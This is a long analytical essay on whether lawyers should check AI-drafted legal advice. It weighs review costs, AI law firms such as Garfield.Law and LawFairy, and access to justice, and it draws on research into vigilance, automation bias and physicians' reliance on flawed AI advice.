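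Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to write to a landlord about broken heating. If prompting takes 5 minutes, checking 12 and correcting 8, AI saves 35 minutes. Suppose instead that the lawyer is writing a research memo that takes five hours, four of them spent finding the relevant cases. If the lawyer has to be sure that the AI has missed nothing important, checking will take most of those four hours, and AI saves less than an hour. The paradox therefore applies most strongly to legal research in which omissions matter.

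The claim that AI has negligible value once its work is checked is much weaker as a general law. That would be true only if checking time always rose in step with the time saved, and there is no reason it should. A lawyer might need two days to compile a timeline from 2,000 emails but only two hours to check the entries if each one links to its email. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) bases the amount of checking on the stakes, with light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work. But some high-stakes details are quick to check, such as the deadline for answering an eviction petition, which is critical to the tenant and takes a lawyer a minute to confirm.

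An online service faces a different limit, which is the time its lawyers spend on review. If a lawyer takes an hour to answer a tenant's question from scratch but 12 minutes to review an AI draft, that lawyer can handle five times as many questions by reviewing drafts. A faster model cannot raise that figure, and a more accurate one can raise it only if the lawyer spends less time on each answer, which is hard to justify without evidence that the model has improved. *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (Owens, 2026) describes a similar limit in Canadian law firms. A lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault saw a six-hour document review finish in one hour, but the senior lawyers who had to approve such work were as scarce as before.

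### Human involvement as a bottleneck

Curl and colleagues write for *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter whose authors expect institutions to determine how quickly AI changes society. They argue that better AI won't automatically get people the legal results they want at lower cost, because of three bottlenecks. Rules on unauthorised practice and law firm ownership restrict who may offer services. Opposing sides can both use AI to do more work, so that winning costs as much as before. Finally, people want humans to decide cases and to understand the contracts they sign.

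The last bottleneck matters most once AI has made legal work abundant. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Yonathan Arbel that AI could increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges could then take longer to reach decisions or delegate more to assistants. Some American courts have already responded to large numbers of debt cases with "judgeless courtrooms", where standards of evidence are lax. In contract work, even if AI instantly drafted fifty perfect clauses, the client would still need time to understand what they meant for the business.

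Curl and colleagues acknowledge that their belief in human involvement is "a normative position and not an empirical claim". Finding that reviewers catch few errors would not refute it, because their case for involving the judge or the client does not depend on catching errors. Their argument therefore gives little support to a rule that a lawyer must read every answer sent to a tenant, since the tenant is the one who has to understand the advice and decide what to do.

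Rules on unauthorised practice can threaten the supply of legal help even when people, not AI, provide it for free. More than 70% of defendants in American debt collection cases lose by default because they don't respond, although many of the claims lack merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay by the other side. Upsolve, a non-profit organisation, trained volunteers to help people complete the form for free and asked a federal court to protect them from the state's rules on unauthorised practice. The judge granted an injunction, but an appeals court overturned it.

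Arizona and Utah have experimented with looser rules. Arizona abolished its restrictions on law firm ownership, and the number of businesses authorised under the change rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah let businesses apply for exemptions from both its ownership and unauthorised practice rules, then tightened the entry requirements, and its number of authorised businesses fell from 39 to 11 over the same period. Utah's regulator had received only twenty complaints in total. Curl and colleagues see scant evidence of harm to consumers, but they point out that clients find it hard to judge legal work even with hindsight. The complaint count therefore excludes clients who cannot tell that they received bad advice.

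### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, a regulated English firm that uses AI to recover small debts, charges very little even though a lawyer still checks documents. Its co-founder Philip Young spent years as a commercial litigator in the City of London. He used to help his brother-in-law, a plumber, with customers who did not pay. The plumber usually wrote off these debts because going to court took too much time and money.

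Ordinary solicitors are rarely a solution for small debts. In *Garfield Law*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, Young explained that the winner of a small claim generally cannot make the loser pay for a lawyer. Jordans Solicitors' *Debt Recovery Price Structure and Guidance* lists a fee of £225 plus VAT for a letter before action, the formal demand that precedes a claim, on a debt of up to £5,000. Young said survey estimates of the small debts that go uncollected in England each year range from £6 billion to more than £23 billion.

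Young and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, spent two years building the system. A conventional program with fixed rules controls the procedure and limits what the language models can do. The user uploads an unpaid invoice, and Garfield checks the time limit for claiming and whether the debtor is solvent. It can then draft letters, issue a claim, respond to a defence and prepare the papers for trial. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* gives the launch prices as £2 for a "polite chaser" and £7.50 for a letter before action. After the firm's first trial in 2026, Garfield's listing in the app store of Xero, an accounting software company, still showed both prices, excluding VAT.

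The SRA took eight months to authorise the firm and announced its decision in May 2025. Garfield may not propose case law, where the risk of hallucination is high, and it needs the client's approval before taking any step. The SRA also said named solicitors would be responsible for all the system's outputs. According to Young, the regulator considered it enough for the product to perform at least as well as a reasonably competent human.

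At the launch, Young was checking every output himself. The Law Gazette, a trade paper for solicitors, said this would not be viable if the system became widely used, and the prices show why. Herrington Carmichael's *debt recovery pricing guide* (2025) lists a rate of £175 an hour before VAT for a paralegal or trainee to work on undefended debts. At that rate, £2 pays for 41 seconds of checking and £7.50 for just over two and a half minutes. Young told Legal Futures that he would move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results.

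He was still reviewing all the outputs in August 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association, and Garfield was reporting to the SRA every quarter. In April 2026, *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, reported that users approve every document before it goes out and that a lawyer also checks any document a language model has helped to create. Garfield had therefore not yet replaced individual checks with sampling for those documents. Young's description does not make clear whether a lawyer checks letters that the fixed rules produce alone.

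Garfield can afford this partly because its volume is small. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that users had started more than 600 claims in just over a year, or fewer than two a day. If each claim produced ten documents and each took 12 minutes to check, the checking would take 1,200 hours, which one full-time reviewer could manage. Garfield also collects the small fixed costs that court rules allow once it issues a claim, which can help pay for the early letters. Its experience does not show that a lawyer could check every document at these prices for a hundred times as many customers.

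The trial concerned £7,000 in fees owed to Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant. Garfield drafted the claim, the reply to a counterclaim and four witness statements. A human barrister argued the case at a three-hour hearing in Wandsworth County Court, and the judge awarded the full sum. Camal Taquidir paid Garfield about £400, according to Owens. Young said that Camal Taquidir could not afford lawyers and that without Garfield the case "would not have existed".

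Owens writes that Garfield prepared the documents with no human lawyer involved, which conflicts with Young's account in April. The court had not published the judgment when the Law Gazette reported the result, and Young said the judge made no comment on the use of AI. The win shows that papers prepared this way can survive scrutiny by an opponent's lawyers, but not how often the system makes mistakes or how many a lawyer had corrected.

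Young, who has a commercial reason to want fewer checks, also told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to adjust Garfield's work and that "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". That could be true if nearly all the documents are correct, but lawyers who approve documents without reading them properly would also make few adjustments. To support the claim, Garfield would need to show how many errors remained after review and how many the reviewers had introduced.

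### LawFairy's alternative

The SRA authorised LawFairy, an immigration law firm, in February 2026. LawFairy (2026) describes its model as "fully deterministic", meaning that the same facts always produce the same result. Its founder, Raj Panasar, a former corporate lawyer who learned to code, turned the immigration rules into a series of fixed decisions. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports that the company had tested the system thousands of times, with immigration lawyers among the testers. Panasar says the system therefore needs no ongoing supervision.

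This means lawyers check the rules that produce the answers instead of each answer, so the cost of their work is spread across all the reports. Suppose lawyers spend 1,000 hours testing a set of rules at $300 an hour. That costs $300,000, or $3 a report if the system produces 100,000 reports, compared with $60 a report for a separate 12-minute review of each. The lawyers would have to test the rules again whenever the law changed. The saving also doesn't necessarily reach the customer, since LawFairy charges £149 for a visa eligibility report, far more than Garfield charges for a letter.

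The method suits questions with fixed criteria, such as whether an applicant meets an income threshold. Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, warned that the system could miss circumstances that call for an exception or for discretion that the rules do not capture. When a case depends on credibility or the right to family life, LawFairy flags it for human input. It passes customers who want advice to other law firms.

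LawFairy also uses generative AI for its interface, according to the Law Gazette, although it says the fixed rules determine its legal outcomes. If such an interface misunderstood a user's account of the facts, the rules would consistently produce the wrong answer. A service for tenants would face this problem often, because people describe their disputes in their own words and leave things out.

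### What people do when reviewed advice is too expensive

Many people with a legal problem get no professional help, and most do not choose between a reviewed answer and an unreviewed one from the same service. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans receive too little help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report that at least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases that American state courts receive each year. In federal civil cases, the share was 27% between 2000 and 2019. They also cite a finding that 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013, before New York City passed a 2017 law to fund lawyers for low-income tenants.

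Some of these people now turn to AI. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints. Detection software attributed text to AI in about 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. The software's mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 first-hand accounts of using AI for legal advice, all posted on Reddit, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users to assess the advice before acting on it. Most accounts mentioned no check. The study concludes that people acted because the advice sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. Some may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit are not typical of everyone with a legal problem. Still, the accounts suggest that people who cannot pay for a lawyer's review often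 get no review at all.

Suppose 1,000 tenants each ask an AI service a question, and 5% of its answers are wrong. If the service is free and has no review, it gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Now suppose mandatory review raises the price to $60, only 200 tenants pay, and 3% of their answers are still wrong. Those tenants get 194 right answers and 6 wrong ones.

The effect of the requirement then depends on the other 800 tenants. If they ask a general chatbot with the same error rate, which OpenAI's terms allow, 40 of them get a wrong answer, so total wrong answers fall only from 50 to 46. A specialised service might have asked better questions or linked to the right court form, in which case switching to a general chatbot could increase the number of errors.

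If the 800 tenants get no advice, the requirement spares 40 of them a wrong answer but denies 760 a right one. The requirement would leave tenants better off overall only if a wrong answer did more than 19 times as much harm, on average, as a right answer did good. That could happen if, for example, wrong answers led tenants to withhold rent unlawfully while right answers mostly confirmed what they already knew. It is less likely for defendants in debt cases, most of whom already lose because they never respond. Even flawed advice could help them if it prompted them to file the form on time.

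### Who pays for unreviewed mistakes

Skipping review saves $60, but somebody then bears the harm from errors that a lawyer would have caught. Lou and Shin argue that people without lawyers are the most likely to get errors from AI and the least able to notice them. Such people tend to bury important facts in a long story, leave others out and repeat popular misconceptions about the law. In one experiment Lou and Shin cite, language models silently filled in missing information 41.1% of the time instead of asking for it. That experiment dates from 2025 and did not involve real litigants, so it does not show how often current models mislead tenants.

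A lawyer who reviews only the finished answer may not notice what the tenant left out. The lawyer's 12 minutes might do more good if, before the AI wrote anything, the lawyer spent them asking the tenant what had happened. That conversation would not count toward compliance with rules that require approval of the output.

Where a New York court has adopted the model rule on AI, litigants without lawyers must also do the review themselves, and they risk sanctions if they fail. Williams found no research on whether these litigants can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

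*AI Debt*, an article on the hidden downsides of generative AI, points out that the person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who has to deal with its mistakes. A tenant who files a brief with invented cases makes the judge and the landlord's lawyer spend time looking for them. The tenant has no reason to consider that lost time when deciding whether to pay $60 for a review. This is an argument for stricter checks on court papers than on private advice.

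If 5% of drafts are wrong and review costs about $3,000 for each error it avoids, reviewing answers about evictions may well be worth the price, since a tenant who loses a home can lose much more than that. But the tenant may not have $60 for a review, and a rule that requires one does not provide the money, though public funding could. Curl and colleagues put all civil legal aid funding in the United States at about $2.7 billion, so reviewing 1.2 million answers for $72 million would take less than 3% of it. At $300 an hour, the same money would pay for 240,000 hours of lawyers' time, which legal aid offices could instead use to represent tenants in court.

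## Laboratory studies of attention, workload and trust in automation

The calculations so far assume that a lawyer catches 60% of wrong answers, regardless of how many there are or how long the lawyer has been reading. Experiments on attention, mostly with radar displays, X-ray images and flight simulators, suggest that nobody's catch rate is that stable. The same careful person catches a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, or when a machine that is usually right has already given an answer.

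### Vigilance during long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had every reason to concentrate. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why. In his test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its rare double jumps (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews.

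*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that people's vigilance declined less when they received a telephone call, took a half-hour break or were told how well they were doing. Urging them to pay close attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they want more evidence before they report a signal. Their attention may also lapse for short periods. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies consistently find a stricter criterion and lapses of attention, but not always a reduced ability to tell a signal from the background.

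The decline does not appear in every task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watching up to 36 sources showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed signals throughout.

### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Eye-tracking research helps to explain this low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

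People miss even rarer targets much more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen airport baggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A legal reviewer may be similarly likely to miss any particular kind of mistake that is this rare, even if errors in general are more common.

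Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggested that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect.

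*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis of this research, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and supported the basic finding. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change, and professionals showed much the same pattern as novices. However, smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. More than half of the qualifying comparisons were also left out because they lacked the necessary data.

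The shift was much larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they were right. It disappeared in some experiments without such feedback, in which people looked for abnormal blood cells or road hazards. Lawyers seldom learn quickly whether an answer they approved was right, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. But radiologists don't get immediate feedback in routine screening either, and they still missed more than twice as many cancers there as in the session with frequent cancers.

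Without feedback, rarity can also lead people to flag too much. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorting items one at a time began to count more borderline cases as members of a category when clear examples became scarce. A lawyer who did this would start "correcting" acceptable sentences without necessarily catching more serious errors.

In simple computer search tasks, people miss some targets because they press the "absent" key too quickly, and they notice the mistake if the software lets them correct it. A review screen with an "approve" button could encourage the same habit, but a lawyer may be unable to take back an answer once it has gone to the client.

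The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these bursts also produced more false alarms.

### Complacency when several tasks compete

A person may monitor a machine well until something else needs attention. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

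When participants had other work to do, those monitoring a system with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those monitoring a system whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or changing.

A lawyer who reviews AI drafts while answering calls and handling their own cases is in a similar position. If the AI performs unevenly, say well on rent arrears and badly on housing subsidies, the lawyer may stay more alert than with a tool whose errors are spread evenly. A reviewer who misses more failures is not necessarily careless, because a busy person has to neglect something and it can be sensible to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one.

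### Automation bias in simulated flight

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people worse at noticing things they would otherwise see. In simulated flights, 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

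Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no alert, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. One student followed none, and 23% followed all six. The missing alerts resemble omissions in an AI draft, and the wrong instructions resemble incorrect content.

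On average, these students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. A lawyer who says that AI makes plenty of mistakes may likewise accept most of the mistakes in a particular set of drafts.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They improved more on the 88 events where the aid was right than they worsened on the 12 where it was wrong. As with errors in legal drafts, whether the overall improvement is worthwhile depends on how serious those 12 events are.

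Students taking part for course credit have little at stake, so they might check more if they were held accountable. In a later experiment with students, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that holding participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced both kinds of error. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors.

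That comparison was made after the experiment, so it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. Lawyers are more like the pilots than like the students, because a licence already makes them answerable for their work. If the pilot result also holds for lawyers, requiring them to certify or sign each AI draft would change little for most of them. The threat of discipline may still keep the least careful lawyers from approving drafts unread, but neither experiment tested this.

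### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate industrial plants because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Yet vigilance research had already found that people are poor at watching for rare events. People also lose skills they no longer practise, so an operator who has mostly watched may have too little skill when taking over, which is when the plant needs the most skill.

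Bainbridge also saw a problem when the computer makes better decisions than the operator. The operator cannot redo the computer's reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A lawyer who has 12 minutes to review the result of a long case law search is in much the same position.

There is now some direct evidence from medicine that professionals can lose skills when they rely on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also concerns a visual skill that doctors use many times a week, which is different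 from legal research. Still, a lawyer who spends years editing answers about evictions without writing one could lose some of the knowledge needed to notice a missing defence.

### From screens and scans to legal drafts

In Mackworth's task, a pointer jump could not be seen again once it had happened. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that mammograms stay in view until the radiologist moves on. A legal draft does too, so a lawyer whose mind wanders can reread the paragraph. Reading is also more active than waiting for a pointer to jump. In Hemmerich and colleagues' terms, it is closer to sustained attention, the continuous processing of a changing task, than to vigilance for rare events. The steep decline in the first half hour is therefore the finding least likely to apply to review, although a lawyer may still tire over a full day.

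The low-prevalence effect should partly carry over to legal review. As in a visual search, a legal reviewer decides when to stop looking, and a run of sound drafts could lead the reviewer to look up fewer authorities or dismiss a small doubt. But people searching for a tool know what a tool looks like, whereas a misstated holding may look exactly like a correct one. A lawyer may miss that kind of error through lack of knowledge, and making errors more frequent would not help.

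Complacency and automation bias are more likely to carry over, because they do not depend on images but on whether a person consults independent evidence after a machine has given an answer. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge, while a lawyer has to open a database and read a case, so lawyers are probably more tempted to skip the check. But a lawyer can use professional knowledge to question the draft and, unlike the students, does not have to steer with a joystick at the same time. None of these experiments used legal text, so they may help explain why a lawyer might miss an error, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

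### One serious error in forty drafts

Suppose a lawyer has 40 drafts to review at 12 minutes each, a full working day. All are well written, and only the thirty-first is seriously wrong. It tells a New York tenant to answer a petition within ten days and wait for the court to set a date, which is broadly right for a case over unpaid rent. But the tenant mentioned an expired lease, which suggests a holdover case, one that a landlord brings on grounds other than unpaid rent. In a holdover case the papers give the court date, so a tenant who waits for another notice could miss the hearing and lose by default.

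After 30 sound drafts, the lawyer expects the next one to be sound too and needs a stronger reason to stop and question it. The tenant's mention of the lease is such a reason, but only if the lawyer reads the message closely, and a client's call about another matter leaves less time for that. The draft has also already labelled the case, and if the lawyer starts from that label, every sentence of the answer looks correct. A lawyer who regularly handled new cases from scratch might have asked first what kind of case it was.

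The laboratory effects can't be multiplied together to estimate the share of errors this lawyer would catch, because they overlap. Much of the decline in detection during long watches and most of the low-prevalence effect appear to be the same growing reluctance to report a doubtful signal.

### Why a more accurate AI can lower the catch rate

The catch rate can fall even if the lawyer stays equally skilled and attentive. Signal detection theory, introduced earlier, shows by how much. Suppose each draft gives the lawyer an overall impression of how suspicious it is. Correct and wrong drafts each vary in a bell curve, and wrong drafts average three standard deviations more suspicious. The lawyer wants as few wrong answers as possible to go out, and treats a missed error and a wrong change as equally bad. The best criterion then gives these results:

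| Share of drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | Missed errors per 1,000 drafts | Wrong changes per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 15 | 6 |
| 2.5% | 61% | 10 | 3 |
| 1% | 49% | 5 | 1 |

As errors become rarer and the best criterion becomes stricter, the catch rate falls from 70% to 49%, but the total number of wrong answers also falls, from about 21 to 6. A lower catch rate therefore does not necessarily mean that clients are worse off.

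A small improvement in the AI could still leave them worse off. If its error rate fell from 5% to 4% and the lawyer's catch rate fell from 70% to 60%, the number of missed errors would rise from 15 to 16 per 1,000 drafts. The catch rate could fall further than in the table if developers fix the obvious mistakes first, because the remaining errors would be harder to spot.

The table also assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong change, the same lawyer should catch about 83% of errors when 1% of drafts are wrong, and accept making about 21 wrong changes per 1,000 drafts. Real reviewers may not adjust that far. In the laboratory study *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants earned more for finding rare targets. The reward improved detection, but rarity had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. A lawyer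 can know that a tenant could lose their home over a missed court date and still, after hundreds of sound drafts, read the next one expecting it to be fine.

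## Trials in which doctors judge AI advice that is sometimes wrong

Researchers can measure a reviewer's catch rate only if they know which outputs are wrong. In medicine, they have given doctors cases with settled answers, along with AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Researchers planted the mistakes in some experiments, while the AI made them on its own in others. The results come closer to a real catch rate than those from studies using radar screens or flight simulators, because the participants are professionals working in their own field.

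### Planted errors in mammograms and written cases

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. Each suggestion was a score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to Sánchez, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

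When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct score about 80% of the time (79.7% for the least experienced, 81.3% for the moderately experienced and 82.3% for the most experienced). When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct score 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and even the most experienced only 45.5%.

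These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

Radiologists cannot look up the right score for a mammogram, so Dratsch's result applies best to legal judgements that also cannot be looked up, such as whether a tenant's evidence is strong enough to justify refusing a settlement. It applies less well to citations, which a lawyer can check by opening the case.

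AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors, but it is the closest medical parallel to an omission in a legal draft. However, the readers had images of the cancer in front of them, while a lawyer reviewing a draft that leaves out a defence may see nothing that points to the omission.

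In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to an AI system for some and to a human expert for others. The advice harmed accuracy to a similar extent in both groups. An associate's memo may mislead a partner just as easily as an AI draft would, so a fair test of legal review would also plant errors in drafts by junior lawyers.

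In April 2026, NEJM AI published a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

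Physicians who received sound recommendations on all six cases scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones on three of the six. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. These averages understate the harm from flawed advice because they include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

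Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of the correct diagnoses came from physicians who never saw the error. Even that 62% would therefore not measure how often physicians caught the error.

As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced the harm. But 20 hours of training did not prevent it. Courts that order lawyers to take an AI course over hallucinated citations, as the judge did in *Withers*, should not assume that the course will make those lawyers reliable reviewers.

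### Draft replies to patients

The tenant's online service is more like a doctor's message inbox than a radiology department. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, separate from their experiment on clinical notes, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

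In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty messages on average. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors.

65% of doctors missed an error and at most 45% changed nothing, so for each faulty draft, at least one doctor in five edited the text and left the error in. A legal service that treated edits as proof of careful reading would have counted those doctors as good reviewers.

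Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the child's ketoacidosis. The AI draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, and a doctor who assumed the child had one would have found little wrong with the rest. A lawyer could make the same mistake when reviewing a draft that treats a holdover case as a claim for unpaid rent.

In one respect this result is more worrying than that of the mammogram experiment, because the patient's message described the symptoms in words, while the mammogram readers had to judge faint shapes in an image. Among the doctors, 90% said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use.

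This simulation is more relevant to law than most medical experiments are, because a lawyer for an online service also reads a layperson's message and a fluent draft, then decides whether to send the draft. But the one-third figure is rough because it comes from only 20 doctors and four errors. Lawyers might be better than the doctors at catching errors that a quick search would reveal, such as outdated guidance, but no better at noticing facts missing from the draft.

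### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A reviewer who rejected every AI answer would never pass on an AI error, but would also lose the benefit of the correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology.

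The AI system, CORA, searched clinical guidelines and a textbook, then gave an answer with the passages it had used. Each physician first answered the question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original answer. The researchers planted no errors, so all the wrong advice came from CORA itself.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. Of the 46, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

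To separate good reliance from bad, Chanda and colleagues used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

- Relative AI reliance covers decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer. The result was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- Relative self-reliance covers decisions in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer. The result was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

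A physician with perfect judgement would score 100% for both AI reliance and self-reliance. One who always deferred to CORA would score 100% for AI reliance and zero for self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. These physicians could partly tell good advice from bad, but they made the wrong choice about a third of the time with each kind.

Self-reliance leaves out the questions that both the physician and the AI got wrong, so it is not the same as a catch rate. The middle two rows of this table come directly from the study, and subtracting them from the study's totals gives the other two.

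| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians ended up right in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%, which is about half the self-reliance score. In 44 of the 92, the physicians had started with a wrong answer of their own, and they ended up wrong in all 44.

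The physicians' first answers were wrong on 27% of the questions that CORA got right and 48% of those it got wrong. Human and AI errors therefore overlapped considerably, as Amoei and colleagues warned they might.

Chanda et al. told the physicians not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside sources. A lawyer who does not know the answer can research it, so a proper check would catch some of the errors that the lawyer and the AI share at first. The 34% figure is more relevant to a lawyer who reads only the draft and its sources. A queue that allows 12 minutes or less for each answer encourages that kind of limited review.

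### Wrong answers with plausible citations

When the physicians had started out wrong and CORA's advice was right, they adopted it much more often if they thought a cited passage supported it, which is the intended effect of citations. They adopted the advice in 76.9% of decisions when they saw support and 34.0% when they did not.

When doctors started with the right answer and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) if they saw no support for the advice in the passages. If they judged that at least one passage supported the wrong answer, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions (35%).

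The physicians had reason to trust the citations. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most of them saw a supporting passage, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But that still left about 7% of the seemingly supported answers wrong. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

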